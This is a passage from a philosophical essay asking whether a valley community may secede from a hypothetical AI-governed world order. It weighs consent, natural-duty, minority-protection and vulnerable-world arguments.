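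A territory like this would make other people's staying better evidence of consent. Someone in Lagos who could move to a decent country outside the order, and who knew that staying would count as agreement, would have a real choice. A benevolent order therefore has a reason to provide such a territory, because without one it can't show that its contented subjects have consented.

It would help the valley's people much less, because they can't take the river with them. The valley itself may be the only territory that would make refusal bearable for them.

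### What people would have agreed to

The order could appeal to extrapolated volition instead of tacit consent, on the grounds that people would consent if they were fully informed. Simmons accepts that an act may show that someone *would* have consented if asked, but he denies that this amounts to consent. In the 1970s, the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin similarly argued against John Rawls that a hypothetical contract is no contract at all. Even if your neighbour would have sold you her car for $5,000, you can't just take it and leave her the money.

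Newdick, in *Power and Consent*, adds that hypothetical consent depends on implausible metaphysics or psychology. This is a fair criticism of philosophers who guess what ideal people would choose, but a superintelligence might predict people's choices very accurately. Dworkin's objection would still apply if the predictions were perfect, because knowing that your neighbour would agree to a sale does not mean that a sale has taken place.

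Hypothetical consent matters most when nobody can ask for actual consent. Surgeons operate on an unconscious crash victim because she would almost certainly agree. But the order can ask everyone, and if people refused after hearing its reasons, it could no longer justify its rule by claiming that they would agree.

Hampton, a political philosopher, argues that hypothetical consent suggests a "Platonic conception of political authority", after the philosopher-kings whom Plato wanted to rule. If informed people would accept the AI-governed order because it governs wisely, then its wisdom is the real justification and their imagined agreement adds nothing. The appeal to hypothetical consent therefore becomes an argument for rule by those who know best, and Estlund's objection applies again.

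An extrapolated refusal might count for more. If the order predicted that people would reject its rule even if they were fully informed, it could hardly claim to be carrying out their deeper wishes.

### Consent and territory

The valley's supporters of independence have probably never consented to the order, unless some of them swore allegiance to it or voted for the handover. But this doesn't entitle them to the valley. Simmons thinks very few people in modern states have consented to their governments either. If lack of consent were enough to justify taking territory, even the single objector would be justified in taking the garden.

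Locke thought people who had consented only tacitly were free to leave, but they had to give up their land first, because governments don't allow anyone to break up their territory.

People who never agreed to obey the order may do nothing wrong by ignoring its commands, at least if it has no source of authority besides consent. That would permit them to disobey, but it would not give them a claim-right against interference. To secede, they also need a valid claim to the territory, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The territory is also home to 60,000 people who haven't consented to a new government.

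Locke could tell dissatisfied people to move to empty land because he thought there was some left. Now that there is none, people who never consented may have a claim to a place of their own. But that place need not be the valley, so the valley's people would have to rely on their occupancy rights to keep the river.

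## Is there a duty to stay in a just order?

The order could admit that nobody has consented to its rule and still argue that the valley must not leave. People have some duties they never agreed to, such as the duty to rescue a drowning child they pass. If supporting a just government is a duty of this kind, the order doesn't need anyone's consent. Waldron (1993), in *Special Ties and Natural Duties*, contrasts theories that base the duty to obey on something people have done, such as consenting or accepting benefits, with theories of natural duty, which base it on the justice of the institutions themselves.

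The argument works only if the order is just. Its lack of elections and its power to dominate people are reasons to doubt that, but we can assume for now that it is just.

### Four versions of the duty

John Rawls gave the best-known version in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). On his account, people must support and comply with just institutions that "exist and apply to us". They must also help establish just arrangements that don't exist yet, at least when this requires little sacrifice. Neither requirement depends on anything a person has said or done. A woman born in the valley would therefore owe the order her support even if she had refused to swear allegiance at eighteen.

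Immanuel Kant's version of the duty is older and stricter. If two farmers each sincerely believe that a stream is theirs and there is no court, each can only give way or use force, and neither has a better right than the other to decide. Kant thought even good-natured people are never safe from violence in this condition, because each has a right to do "what seems just and good to him". In section 42 of the *Doctrine of Right* (1797), he concluded that people who cannot avoid living side by side must leave this "state of nature" and enter a common legal order, and that they may force their neighbours to join. Ripstein's *Three Defects in the State of Nature* (2009) quotes lectures in which Kant told people to stop seeking "right according to your own judgment" and leave the matter to a legislator and a judge.

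*Kant, Political Justification and Unilateral Secession* argues that, for Kant, nobody has a conclusive right to land except within a political society. The valley's people could not take their land out of the order, because their title to it would depend on the order's law. On this reading, they could secede unilaterally only if the order had already collapsed into a state of nature.

Waldron uses Kant to defend Rawls. People need to settle conflicts with their neighbours first, since those are the most frequent and dangerous, so a just institution may reasonably serve a single territory. People there owe it their support if it is just, it can do justice in that territory, and there is a good reason to recognise it instead of any rival. Waldron calls this last condition legitimacy. Only one institution in a territory can meet it, because rival enforcers would fight and because some rules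 work only if everyone follows the same ones. For example, driving on the left is as fair as driving on the right, but everyone on a road must keep to the same side. A government usually meets this condition if it is already dominant and unchallenged.

In *Samaritanism and the Duty to Obey the Law*, Wellman starts from the dangers of life without a state. Even well-meaning people would disagree about the rules, criminals would have little to fear, and victims would punish the wrong person or punish too harshly, which would start feuds. He argues that only states can prevent this, and that they do so without unreasonably burdening the people they coerce. He has also imagined a mechanic who can rescue people in danger only by building a bus from parts that belong to Alice, Beth and Carolyn. He thinks the mechanic may take the parts without their permission, and that a state may likewise make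 people share in rescuing one another from lawlessness.

### The argument against leaving

None of these philosophers was writing about rule by an AI. Combined and applied to the order, their theories support the following argument:

1. Everyone has a duty to support justice and to help protect others from lawlessness, whether or not they have agreed to it.
2. People who live side by side can have justice only under a common legal order, so none of them may withdraw from it and judge their own case.
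3. People must therefore support and obey the institution that does justice where they live, if it is just, effective and legitimate.
4. The AI-governed order is just and effective, and it is legitimate because it has no rival anywhere.
5. Everyone must therefore support and obey the order.
6. People who secede stop supporting and obeying the order.
7. Nobody may therefore secede from the order while it remains just.

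If this argument succeeds, the valley's people don't even have permission to leave, let alone a claim-right.

### Why this state and not another?

Simmons objects that a natural duty can't tie anyone to one particular state. If France and New Zealand are both just, a duty to support just institutions gives a New Zealander as much reason to support France as her own country. In *Justification and Legitimacy*, Simmons (1999) argues that a general duty to promote justice doesn't require people to pay taxes to their own just state any more than it requires them to send money to a needier one abroad. He compares a just state to a well-run business, which may be good to have around but can't make people its customers.

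Rawls limited his duty to institutions that "apply to us", but it isn't obvious what this means. Simmons imagined an institute in Montana that distributes benefits fairly among philosophers, expands eastward and asks him for dues. The institute applies to him in a weak sense, because he is a philosopher, but he denies that he has to pay.

Waldron replies that although the institute treats its members fairly, justice doesn't require anyone to help philosophers. If the institute instead helped homeless people who had a just claim to more support, and no other organisation did, people might well have to pay. For the case of France and New Zealand, he distinguishes insiders from outsiders. A father may divide a cake equally among his five children without giving a slice to the boy next door, who has had cake at home. New Zealand's courts likewise exist to do justice among people in New Zealand,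 who must accept the courts' decisions, while people in France need only refrain from sabotaging the courts.

### When there is only one just order

Most of this dispute disappears under a worldwide order. A New Zealander who preferred to support France would find the same government there, and nobody could send money to a just state that needed it more, because no other state would exist. Everyone would also be an insider, since the order would settle everyone's claims.

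Kant's argument also becomes stronger. Waldron (2011), in *The Principle of Proximity*, holds that people should form political communities with those who live near them, especially those they would otherwise fight. *Putting proximity in its place* (2020) objects that nearness is a matter of degree, so it can't divide the world into separate peoples when almost everyone seems to live side by side. This objection is a problem for defenders of separate states but not for the world order, because the order has no borders to justify.

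Miller points out that Kant's reasoning seems to lead to a world state, although Kant rejected one. Kant thought that laws lose their force as a government's territory grows, and he feared a universal despotism that would end in "the graveyard of freedom". A superintelligence could enforce the law equally well everywhere, which removes the first worry but makes the second worse.

The duty to stay would be stronger than it is in ordinary politics, because someone who left the world order would have no other just state to join. A person who moves from Britain to Canada, by contrast, can go on supporting a just state.

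Simmons's objection still has some force, because he also asks why people must belong to any state at all. The only insurance company in a town can't make people buy its policies. But Simmons accepts that people must join a state if membership is the only way to fulfil another duty. This exception is more likely to apply when there is only one just state, so the valley would need to show that it could fulfil that duty from outside the state.

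### Founding another just government

The valley's people want to live under law, with courts, police and a parliament of their own, and Rawls's duty includes helping to create just institutions. According to Miller, Stilz similarly thinks that people who feel alienated from their state must submit to "some reasonably just coercer", but perhaps not to the one they have now.

A follower of Waldron could answer that the valley already has a legitimate government and can't have two. This is a good argument against setting up rival courts while the order's courts are still working, but a weak one against a transfer of power on a fixed date. Waldron requires one institution in each territory, not one for the whole world, and the valley would again have exactly one government after the transfer.

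But Kant's problem would recur between the valley and its neighbors. If the valley dammed its river, farmers downstream would have a dispute with it and no common judge. This reply therefore succeeds only if the valley agrees with its neighbors in advance on how to settle such disputes, for example through a treaty and a joint court. Kant proposed a league of states for much the same purpose.

The valley's 60,000 opponents of independence could also complain, because Kant's argument would let the new government force them to join it. Miller raises this problem for Waldron, who thinks an empire could settle people's disputes but not respectfully, since they may have their own views about the solution. Miller asks why it is more respectful to let a local majority dominate a minority. One answer is that the minority in an independent valley could vote and might win the next election, whereas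 nobody can vote the order out.

### Staying out of the way

In 1985, French agents bombed the Greenpeace ship *Rainbow Warrior* in Auckland harbour and killed an activist. French officials were then unhelpful to the New Zealand police, and many people believe they urged their agents to lie in court. Waldron argues that obstructing the investigation was wrong even though the officials had never consented to New Zealand's laws or benefited from them. He concludes that everyone has a duty not to undermine just institutions anywhere.

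Simmons agrees that people shouldn't undermine a just state, but denies that refusing to join one undermines it. On this view, the valley would have to return fugitives and leave the order's courts alone, but it would not have to belong to the order.

This reply only partly succeeds. Waldron thinks insiders must also accept an institution's decisions about their own claims. The French officials in the *Rainbow Warrior* case were outsiders, so the case can't show whether the valley's people may stop being insiders. At most, the reply shows that people may decline to be members, not that they may take the valley and its 60,000 opponents of independence with them.

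### Does the order need the valley?

The mechanic may take Alice's part because the bus won't run without it, but taking it would be theft if he had a working bus and a warehouse full of spares. The order is much more like the mechanic with the spares, since it could easily manage without the valley. Simmons holds that people may stay out of an arrangement, even one essential to others' well-being, as long as it can succeed without them. He adds that a state can solve the problems of lawlessness without everyone taking part.

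No single taxpayer is indispensable to an ordinary state, but it is unfair for one to stop paying because the others then have to pay more. Under the order, machines do the work, so nobody's burden would grow if the valley left. A duty to do a fair share of the rescuing therefore requires very little of people when the order can do it without their contributions.

Klosko, in *Duties to assist others and political obligations*, argues more broadly that theories based on rescue can't justify political obligations in the way their defenders want. The valley's case doesn't depend on that broader claim, because Wellman himself lets people leave once they can do so without causing chaos.

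This is probably the valley's best reply, but it would fail if the new government collapsed or began to persecute its opponents. People there would then need rescuing, and Wellman's own argument would allow the order to step in. The reply would also fail if independence put outsiders in serious danger.

### An order that permits no alternative

The duty to stay never arises if the order is unjust. Waldron notes that most people think an institution is just only if it is democratic, which the order isn't. Rawls's wording also covers institutions that are "as just as it is reasonable to expect in the circumstances". That might include the order if nothing better is possible in a world with superintelligence, but not if it could safely hold elections or let the valley go and refuses to do either.

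Calling the order unjust merely because it forbids secession would be circular, since the dispute is about whether people may secede. But people who want to leave have a narrower complaint if the order abolished the other just governments. Their duty to stay is unusually strong because they have no other just government to support, and the order can't fairly benefit from having removed the alternatives. Similarly, a hospital couldn't hold a patient to a promise it extracted by infecting her.

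A former state's complaint that the order abolished its government would be strongest if that government had been just. Even if the order had abolished no governments, it would still need a reason to stop people from founding one.

### What if the valley would be less just?

Suppose a valley became independent, held free elections and tortured nobody, but its judges wrongly convicted three people a year, while the order's courts convict no innocent people. The valley would be decent but less just than the order.

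Kant's version would hardly change, because his state has to settle disputes under law but doesn't have to be the fairest one available. Wellman's wouldn't change much either, since he wants to rescue people from lawlessness and the valley would have law. Rawls's version becomes a more serious obstacle to secession, because replacing a more just institution with a less just one doesn't seem to promote justice. But he asks people to create just arrangements only when the burden on them is small, and giving up self-government permanently could be a large burden. Waldron discusses only fully just institutions, so his argument doesn't settle this case.

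Theorists of secession would also disagree. Weltman would count the three wrongful convictions a year against the valley's independence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Stilz has a lower standard, requiring only that an alienated minority's priorities be consistent with basic justice and that institutional reform could feasibly address them. A decent valley could meet this standard, but it would usually gain only self-government rather than independence.

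The objections to judging the valley's hospitals against the order's apply to its courts too, so a decent minimum seems the fairer test.

The three people convicted each year would still have a serious complaint, especially if they had voted to stay. The valley could let anyone move back to the order, but that wouldn't help someone already in prison. It could also let prisoners ask the order to examine the evidence against them, and let the valley's human judges decide how to respond to the findings.

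## Can a single person secede?

If the duty to stay is as weak as supporters of the valley's independence hope, it is hard to see why only a large group should be free of it. A single objector never consented to the order either, and the order needs one person's garden even less than it needs the valley.

### The right to ignore the state

In *The Right to Ignore the State* (1851), the philosopher Herbert Spencer argued that anyone may give up the state's protection and stop paying for it. He started from a "law of equal freedom", under which people may do whatever they like as long as they leave others equally free. He saw government as an agent that people hire together for their safety. If A and B want to hire an agent and C doesn't, they can't make C join, and Spencer thought the same was true among three million people. He held that someone who drops out wrongs nobody, because "his position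 is a passive one".

Spencer thought the right would work only to the extent that people behaved morally, and that in a vicious community it would lead to anarchy. He left the chapter out of the 1892 edition of his book. The anarchists who reprinted it in 1913 inferred that he had changed his mind, but pointed out that he had never answered his own arguments.

Spencer's outlaw leaves the state without taking any territory. Elsewhere in the same book, Spencer denied that anyone can own land privately. So on his early view, a single objector could stop dealing with the AI-governed order but could not claim any land, even a garden.

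The Anarchist Library's *Panarchy* is a translation of an 1860 essay by the Belgian writer Paul Émile de Puydt, who wanted people to be able to change governments without moving house. Each community would open a "Bureau of Political Membership", where citizens would fill in a form asking for a monarchy, a republic or something else. They would then obey and pay only the government they had chosen, while their neighbours obeyed another. If subjects of two governments had a dispute, the governments would follow the same rules as peaceful neighbouring states. Matters that affected everyone in a district would go to a common authority, as in a federation. A group too small to pay for its preferred government would have to join an existing one until it had recruited enough members.

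Part of this already exists in Lebanon, where fifteen religious laws govern marriage, divorce and custody. Two couples in the same Beirut apartment block may divorce under different rules, but they share a criminal law and a police force.

De Puydt's scheme would suit the 40 million scattered opponents of AI. They get no territory under choice theory because they have no majority anywhere, but with his scheme they could have a human-run parliament, courts and schools wherever they live. The order would still serve as de Puydt's common authority, with the final say over everything they shared with their neighbours.

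Simmons also lets individuals refuse a state's authority, but he normally holds them to any consent they have given. In *Lockeans versus Nationalists on Territorial Rights*, Miller distinguishes him from Robert Nozick and Hillel Steiner, whose theories let people withdraw at any time. The libertarian Murray Rothbard thought that even people who had consented could leave, although they might owe damages for breaking the agreement.

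A reviewer of Simmons in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews objects that, under his theory, an Indian subject of the British Empire and a resident of Liverpool who had never consented to British rule have the same complaint. The Indian's complaint seems much stronger. By this reasoning, the people of the former state, who resemble the Indian subject, would have a stronger complaint than the single objector, who is closer to the Liverpool resident.

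### Why most theorists give the right to groups

*Secession, Group Rights and the Grounds of Political Obligation* notes that Buchanan finds the question of individual secession "intriguing". But his theory ties control of territory to providing justice there, and one person can't supply courts and police. If a state singles out one person for persecution, that person usually needs a fair trial or asylum more than a separate country.

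Altman and Wellman expected the viability condition, which for them includes having a continuous territory, to prevent "hyper-balkanization", in which tiny sovereign pockets fill a state's territory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar worry about a domino effect, in which ever smaller groups vote to leave, and says that choice theorists answer it the same way.

Angell and Huseby argue that requiring states to be viable can't rule out secession by very small groups. The obvious reason to think small states unviable is that they can't defend themselves. But Altman and Wellman hold that a colonial power's wrongdoing doesn't cancel a colony's right to secede, so they can't say that a small group loses its right because others might attack it. If wrongdoing by others could cancel the right, a state could block any secession by threatening to poison its own citizens' drinking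 water, because the condition also requires the remaining state to be viable.

If a new state doesn't have to be able to defend itself, it mainly has to protect its own members' human rights and respect everyone else's. Angell and Huseby conclude that a single landowner might qualify. They see this as a merit of choice theory, because it allows many small-scale ways of life, and add that the right is only pro tanto. Under the AI-governed order, the argument from defence fails more simply, because 5 million people could no more resist a superintelligence than one person could.

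The other reason for giving the right to groups is that scattered exits would break up a jurisdiction. The philosopher Cara Nine has questioned whether the idea of a territory built from individual landholdings is coherent, and *May Lockean Doughnuts Have Holes?* (2008) defends the idea against her. But even a coherent territory could be unworkable if police had to check at each house whose law applied.

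The reviewer of Simmons offers a Kantian version of this objection. An anarchist who regularly deals with other people may have to obey a state, because their rights need common institutions to define and enforce them. But a state may force unwilling people to belong only if this is essential to others' freedom. It should let them form a separate political unit if that unit would be minimally just, feasible and stable. Whether a single person may leave would then depend largely on what is feasible, which a superintelligence could greatly change.

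### A different law for every household

If the valley has 80,000 households and each has its own law, about 3.2 billion pairs of households could have a dispute under two different laws. No human legal system could work out rules for them all. A superintelligence probably could. Before you signed a contract with your neighbour, it could also warn you that his law would let him cancel it. De Puydt's smallest minorities would no longer need to recruit anyone, because a government for one person would cost almost nothing.

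This would answer the practical objection wherever a law mainly affects one household. One family could let its eighteen-year-olds swim the river while the family next door forbade it. It wouldn't help where neighbours need the same rule. They can't each decide whether the river has a dam, and a household can't exempt itself from the law against burglary. Some shared law would have to remain, along with somebody to apply it.

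A more serious difficulty is that the AI would run all these legal systems. The single objector would have a personal code of law, but the ruler they wanted to escape would interpret and enforce it. This would work well for people who dislike the order's decisions, but it would give very little self-government to people who reject its authority.

The objector could avoid this by relying on human arbitrators, and people have done something similar. For about three centuries, farmers in medieval Iceland chose which chieftain to follow without having to move, and followers of different chieftains lived side by side. But they shared one body of law and one national assembly, so they were still under a common jurisdiction.

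### Splitting the valley again

The valley's 60,000 opponents of independence want to stay in the order, but their neighbours want to take them out. Miller says choice theorists such as Beran, Altman and Wellman let a region secede only if it allows its own minorities to do the same. The two southern towns could therefore vote to rejoin the order. They wouldn't need to be viable by themselves, since they would be returning to a working government.

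That would still leave 20,000 people under a government they don't want. Suppose one district of the southern towns has 8,000 residents, 6,000 of whom want to go with the valley. If the district switched back, the number would fall only to 16,000. Each further split would help fewer people and add more borders, and the last borders would run through the homes of couples who disagree.

Stopping well before that would be sensible. The valley might let whole towns opt out within two years of independence, as long as this didn't cut anyone off from water or a hospital. The 10,000 opponents scattered through the rest of the valley would need a different option.

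### What would the new state owe its opponents?

Lister argues that choice theorists can't treat a vote on secession as an ordinary vote, where losing doesn't normally wrong anybody. If they did, a whole country could vote to stay together and the region that wanted to leave would have no complaint. Choice theorists say that keeping people in a state they reject violates an important right, so by their own reasoning the valley would violate the rights of residents who opposed secession. Treating those residents well afterwards wouldn't change this, since the world order treated the valley's people well too.

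Lister proposes helping opponents of secession move if they want to. The new state might promise to buy their homes and businesses at pre-secession prices if nobody else would. The old state would have to take them back as full members, and anyone who stayed would keep full rights in the new state. The aim is to undo the violation of their rights, not to make them as happy as they were before.

He thinks the problem arises under every theory of secession, including secession by agreement. If everyone in Spain and everyone in the United States outside Florida voted to give Florida to Spain, it would still be unjust to turn Floridians into Spaniards without their consent. But who should pay for the move depends on why the secession was justified:

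| Reason for secession | Wrong done to opponents by including them | Who should help them move |
|---|---|---|
| The majority's choice | Denies them the self-determination that the majority claimed | The new state |
| A serious injustice | None, if the new state treats them justly | The old state, because its injustice caused the split; both states if the new one mistreats them |
| An agreement between the two sides | Changes their citizenship without their consent | Both states |

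Suppose the valley's opponents live in 24,000 homes worth $200,000 each. Buying them all would cost $4.8 billion, which might be more than an independent valley produced in a year. But it would be less than 4% of the $125 billion the valley could claim as its equal share of the world's wealth. If the order let the valley leave with nothing, it probably couldn't afford to treat its opponents fairly.

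Lister adds that this expense would discourage secessionists from claiming land whose residents don't want to join them. If the southern towns stayed with the order, the valley's bill would fall to about $800 million.

Relocation would not help opponents of secession who love the river as much as the secessionists do. They might prefer dual membership, which would let them stay in the valley while keeping the right to return to the order and use its hospitals. They could also choose the order's law for marriage and inheritance, as de Puydt might have suggested. They would still have to obey the valley's criminal law, and their neighbours might resent their ability to call on the ruler of the world in a quarrel.

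None of these options would let the scattered opponents keep living by the river under the order's government, though their occupancy rights are as strong as anyone's. A choice theorist can reply only that somebody has to lose, and that fewer people lose if the valley secedes.

### Children and others who can't easily leave

An offer to buy the homes of people who want to leave is little use to a child. The political philosopher Susan Moller Okin criticised the view that a group may treat its members as it likes as long as they are free to go. In a 2002 article, she argued that girls in many religious and cultural groups get less education than boys, marry young, and learn to accept a subordinate place. As a result, the people with the most reason to leave are often the least able to. Even if they can leave, they may lose their family and everyone they know. Okin thought that nobody should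 have to choose between that loss and submission.

She was writing about groups inside liberal states, where a girl who runs away can at least reach the state's police. If the girl's community had seceded, she would have to reach the border first. Matthew Webb raises the possibility that a group might leave a liberal state to found an illiberal one. Stilz would deny such a group independence, but a community might become unjust only after it had left.

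Okin's argument also gives a strong reason against sovereign households. A hermit who secedes has nobody to oppress, but a father who secedes with his wife and daughter becomes their legislature, police and court, leaving them nobody to appeal to. Even if a superintelligence made law cheap to provide, this danger would remain unless the AI kept the power to overrule him. Angell and Huseby's test supports the same conclusion, because it requires a state to protect its members' human rights. An adult might therefore be free to withdraw from the order, but not to withdraw other members of the household.

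The order would seem to keep some duty to the valley's children. It owed them protection before independence, and their parents' votes can't waive it for them. But a benevolent order could find children on every street in the valley who would be better off under its care, which would give it a reason to take the valley back. Before independence, the two sides could agree on a short list of wrongs that would justify intervention. It would include wrongs such as killing, enslavement, sexual abuse and forced marriage, but not schools worse than the order's. Human judges from outside the valley could decide whether one of these wrongs had occurred.

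For less extreme cases, the valley should give young people a realistic chance to leave. In *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), the US Supreme Court let Amish parents take their children out of school after the eighth grade. Justice William Douglas, who partly dissented, thought the courts should have asked the children what they wanted. The valley could teach every child enough to live in the order and let teenagers talk privately to an adviser from outside. It could also pay for each eighteen-year-old to spend a year in the order before deciding where to live.

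### A say over other people's wishes

The researcher Thomas Cederborg has proposed a way to protect individuals without requiring anyone to leave. He worries that an AI that does what a group wants could be terrible for a member of the group, because some of the group's wishes are about her. He mainly criticizes coherent extrapolated volition, including a version in which delegates for everyone's extrapolated wishes negotiate over what the AI should do. In his thought experiment, the AI ends up punishing people whom others see as heretics, each in a place designed to hurt that particular person, which he considers far worse than extinction.

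Cederborg would give each person meaningful influence over whether the AI adopts preferences that refer to her. If Anna's neighbours wanted the AI to punish her for not praying, she would have a real say in whether it adopted that wish, but it could help them pray every morning without consulting her. He would build this influence into the AI from the start, because designers may overlook a flaw and a safeguard such as Yudkowsky's last judge may fail to catch it. He considers this influence necessary for safety, but not sufficient.

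Defenders of coherent extrapolated volition could reply that people might already want, deep down, to respect such boundaries and let each person's wishes count most in their own life. That might be true, but Anna would then be safe only if everyone else's deeper wishes turned out that way.

The proposal doesn't settle how much influence people need over wishes that refer to them. That influence can't always amount to a veto, because a burglar could then veto other people's wish to have him arrested. The wish for an independent valley also refers to each of the 60,000 people who oppose it, so a veto would let any one of them keep the other 199,999 people in the world order. Somebody would also have to decide which wishes refer to whom, and somebody would have to represent babies.

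This protection might be worth more to a single objector than a sovereign garden. After independence, the neighbours would still have wishes about the objector, and the AI next door could still act on them. Cederborg's protection would apply wherever the objector lived, without taking land from anyone or forcing anyone else to leave. But the objector would remain under the AI's authority, and the valley's people would have no parliament or courts of their own. The protection would also restrain only the AI, so it would not keep a daughter safe from a dangerous father.

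## Would allowing exit endanger everyone else?

A dangerous community that left could threaten billions of people who had no say in its departure. Those people might fear that exit would spread until no government was left, or that a community that left would shelter criminals, start wars, or build a rival superintelligence or a weapon that could kill everyone. An AI-governed order would have little reason to worry about collapse or war, but more reason to worry about the weapon.

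### Does secession lead to anarchy?

When Abraham Lincoln became president in March 1861, seven slave states had already declared that they were leaving the United States. In *President Abraham Lincoln's First Inaugural Address*, he called secession "the essence of anarchy". He argued that no constitution can settle every question in advance, so people will divide into majorities and minorities, and government can continue only if one side gives way. If a minority secedes rather than give way, he warned, it sets a precedent that a minority of its own will later use against it. He asked why part of the new Confederacy might not secede again in a year or two.

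One secession can lead to another. When Virginia joined the Confederacy, its north-western counties refused to go with it, and in 1863 they became the state of West Virginia. But no region has left Norway since it became independent, so one secession doesn't always lead to more. Constitutions can also slow secession down. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Ethiopia's constitution includes a right to secede but requires two supermajorities and a waiting period.

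Lincoln's speech is an awkward source for defenders of AI rule. He was defending government by a majority that changes as people change their minds, and he thought that rejecting it led to anarchy or despotism. Majority rule is already gone under the AI-governed order, since nobody can vote the AI out, and the valley's supporters of independence want to restore it. Lincoln also accepted that people who grow weary of their government have a "revolutionary right to dismember or overthrow it".

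The order would not collapse even if a thousand communities left, because a superintelligence could still keep the peace among those who stayed. A human government, by contrast, depends on most people obeying it most of the time. Anarchy would be a greater danger to those who left if they kept splitting into smaller groups, which the viability condition is meant to prevent.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a more careful version of Lincoln's objection. A government that lets a region with no grievance secede may help establish a rule that any local majority can leave. Without an impartial judge, groups that fail choice theory's conditions would then use the rule too. This is a serious worry among states, but the AI-governed order could examine each group's claim before letting it leave.

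### A base for crime or war

Lincoln also expected disputes across the new border to get worse. He said a husband and wife can divorce and move out of each other's reach, but the parts of a country remain neighbours. "Can aliens make treaties easier than friends can make laws?" he asked. He predicted that the South would revive the foreign slave trade and that the North would stop returning fugitive slaves altogether.

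Most people today would be horrified by the first of these predictions and welcome the second. A border can protect both the innocent and the guilty people who flee across it. If a kidnapper hid in an independent valley, the order would have good reason to want him back. But if a dissident fled there after criticising the AI, the valley would be providing the refuge its founders hoped for. An extradition treaty could cover acts that are crimes on both sides of the border, and human judges could hear objections from anyone who claimed the charge was political.

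War is an even weaker reason to refuse exit. The valley could not fight the order. Two independent communities might fight each other over a river, but the order could stop the violence from spreading to its own territory. Crime and war are therefore reasons for treaties and border checks, at least while the leavers have only ordinary weapons.

### High-risk and low-risk secessions

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that the main theories of secession all neglect risk. It contrasts Croatia, which left Yugoslavia in the early 1990s, with Norway. Serbs in Croatia remembered the massacres of the Second World War, and Croatia declared independence without committing itself to protect minorities. This made it easy for Serbian leaders who wanted a Greater Serbia to mobilise Croatia's Serbs, and a genocidal conflict followed. Anyone who knew the region's history could have expected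 violence. Norway left peacefully, and there had been little reason to expect violence there.

The encyclopedia concludes that remedial theory suits high-risk secessions like Croatia's, while choice theory suits low-risk ones like Norway's. Sweden could not reasonably have demanded that Norwegians prove they had suffered a serious injustice. But where war is likely, a group that has suffered no injustice should settle for self-government within the state. The greater the risk, the worse the injustice must be to justify leaving. If secession would probably set off a nuclear holocaust, even extreme injustice might not justify it.

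Wellman's conditions for secession require only that the two resulting governments be able to function, so they don't address the danger to others. Two well-run states can still go to war and draw in their neighbours. In his most recent work, Buchanan makes the right to secede depend partly on whether existing institutions can reduce the risks. By that standard, a superintelligence that could prevent wars would make many more secessions acceptable.

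Considering only the risk of war, the valley looks safer than Norway. But if 200,000 people could secretly make a weapon that killed billions, the valley would be far more dangerous than Croatia. Its claim to a right to leave, despite having suffered no injustice, therefore depends on how likely such a weapon is.

### The vulnerable world

*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey, meaning mixed or moderately harmful. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Most people would never have used one, but a few would have, out of hatred, delusion or curiosity, and they would have been enough to ruin hundreds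 of cities.

Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that, if technology keeps advancing, it will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states can't reliably stop individuals from breaking the law, nothing reliably makes states cooperate, and people have a wide range of motives. By devastation he means the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. He doesn't claim that the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

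Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would commit mass destruction whatever the punishment. At one in a million, the order would have 8,000 such people among its subjects. The valley would have slightly less than a one-in-five chance of containing at least one, but a thousand valleys would contain about 200. Persuasion would not help much, because a single person might be enough to cause mass destruction. Bostrom estimates that halving the number of such people would reduce this kind of risk by only 5% or 10%.

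He therefore argues that only very effective policing combined with strong global governance could protect the world against most black balls. If one person could start a pandemic that killed billions, even one state without adequate safeguards would be unacceptable. A state that refused them out of respect for privacy would resemble a failed state that harbours terrorists, however well it governed otherwise. If the valley refused them, its neighbours would have grounds for complaint, even if the valley had fair courts and peaceful people.

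A reply on the economist Robin Hanson's blog, also titled *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, argues that there is reason to doubt that small groups are becoming able to do more damage, because nobody has produced a data series that shows it. It also argues against designing policy around unlikely extremes, since "bad cases make bad law". The lack of data is a fair objection to claims that the trend already exists, but it is less reassuring about a world with superintelligence, where past trends would be a poor guide to what a small group could build.

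The grandchildren of people who left to escape AI rule might build a rival superintelligence, either because they don't share their grandparents' objections or because they want protection. Bostrom notes that a race to build superintelligence can force the leading developer to choose between launching an unsafe system and losing its lead to someone more reckless. The order would start with an enormous lead, so the valley would pose this danger only if it could catch up unnoticed.

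### Would many powers be safer than one?

Bostrom's argument seems to favour keeping everyone under one authority, but a single authority is dangerous too. In *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks*, Peterson, Miller and Duettmann describe civilisation as already a kind of superintelligence, made up of people, institutions and machines that mostly deal with one another voluntarily. They think it is safe largely because it has no single goal. If engineers could control the first advanced AI well enough to give it good values, they could instead use that control to create many AIs that serve different people and keep one another in check.

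They compare this with the United States Constitution, whose framers cared more about preventing tyranny than designing an ideal government. A single AI in charge would be a benevolent dictator at best. Following the philosopher Karl Popper, they think asking who should be dictator is the wrong question.

Bostrom accepts part of this. He warns that a world government would create a single point of failure, because if its leaders adopted a harmful ideology, they might never allow the experiments that would reveal a better way to live.

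Peterson and colleagues also accept part of Bostrom's case. To guard against advanced weapons, they propose a network of automatic systems that would watch one another and together hold an "effective monopoly of force". They admit they have no simple answer to the danger that, before the network exists, each side might strike first for fear that the other will. Bostrom and Peterson's group therefore both want somebody to be able to stop such weapons, and disagree mainly about whether one authority should have that power.

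The case for many powers only partly supports letting the valley leave. Checks and balances work between parties of roughly similar strength, and the valley could not restrain the order. But it could keep human government going as an experiment that other people could learn from. Its doctors and judges would also still know how to do their jobs if the order ever broke down.

### A one-in-a-million risk

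Suppose that each exit carries a one-in-a-million chance of killing all 8 billion people. The expected number of deaths from one exit is 8 billion divided by a million, or 8,000. If the risks are independent, they add up as follows:

| Number of exits | Chance of catastrophe | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1 million | 8,000 |
| 1,000 | about 1 in 1,000 | about 8 million |
| 1 million | about 63% | about 5 billion |

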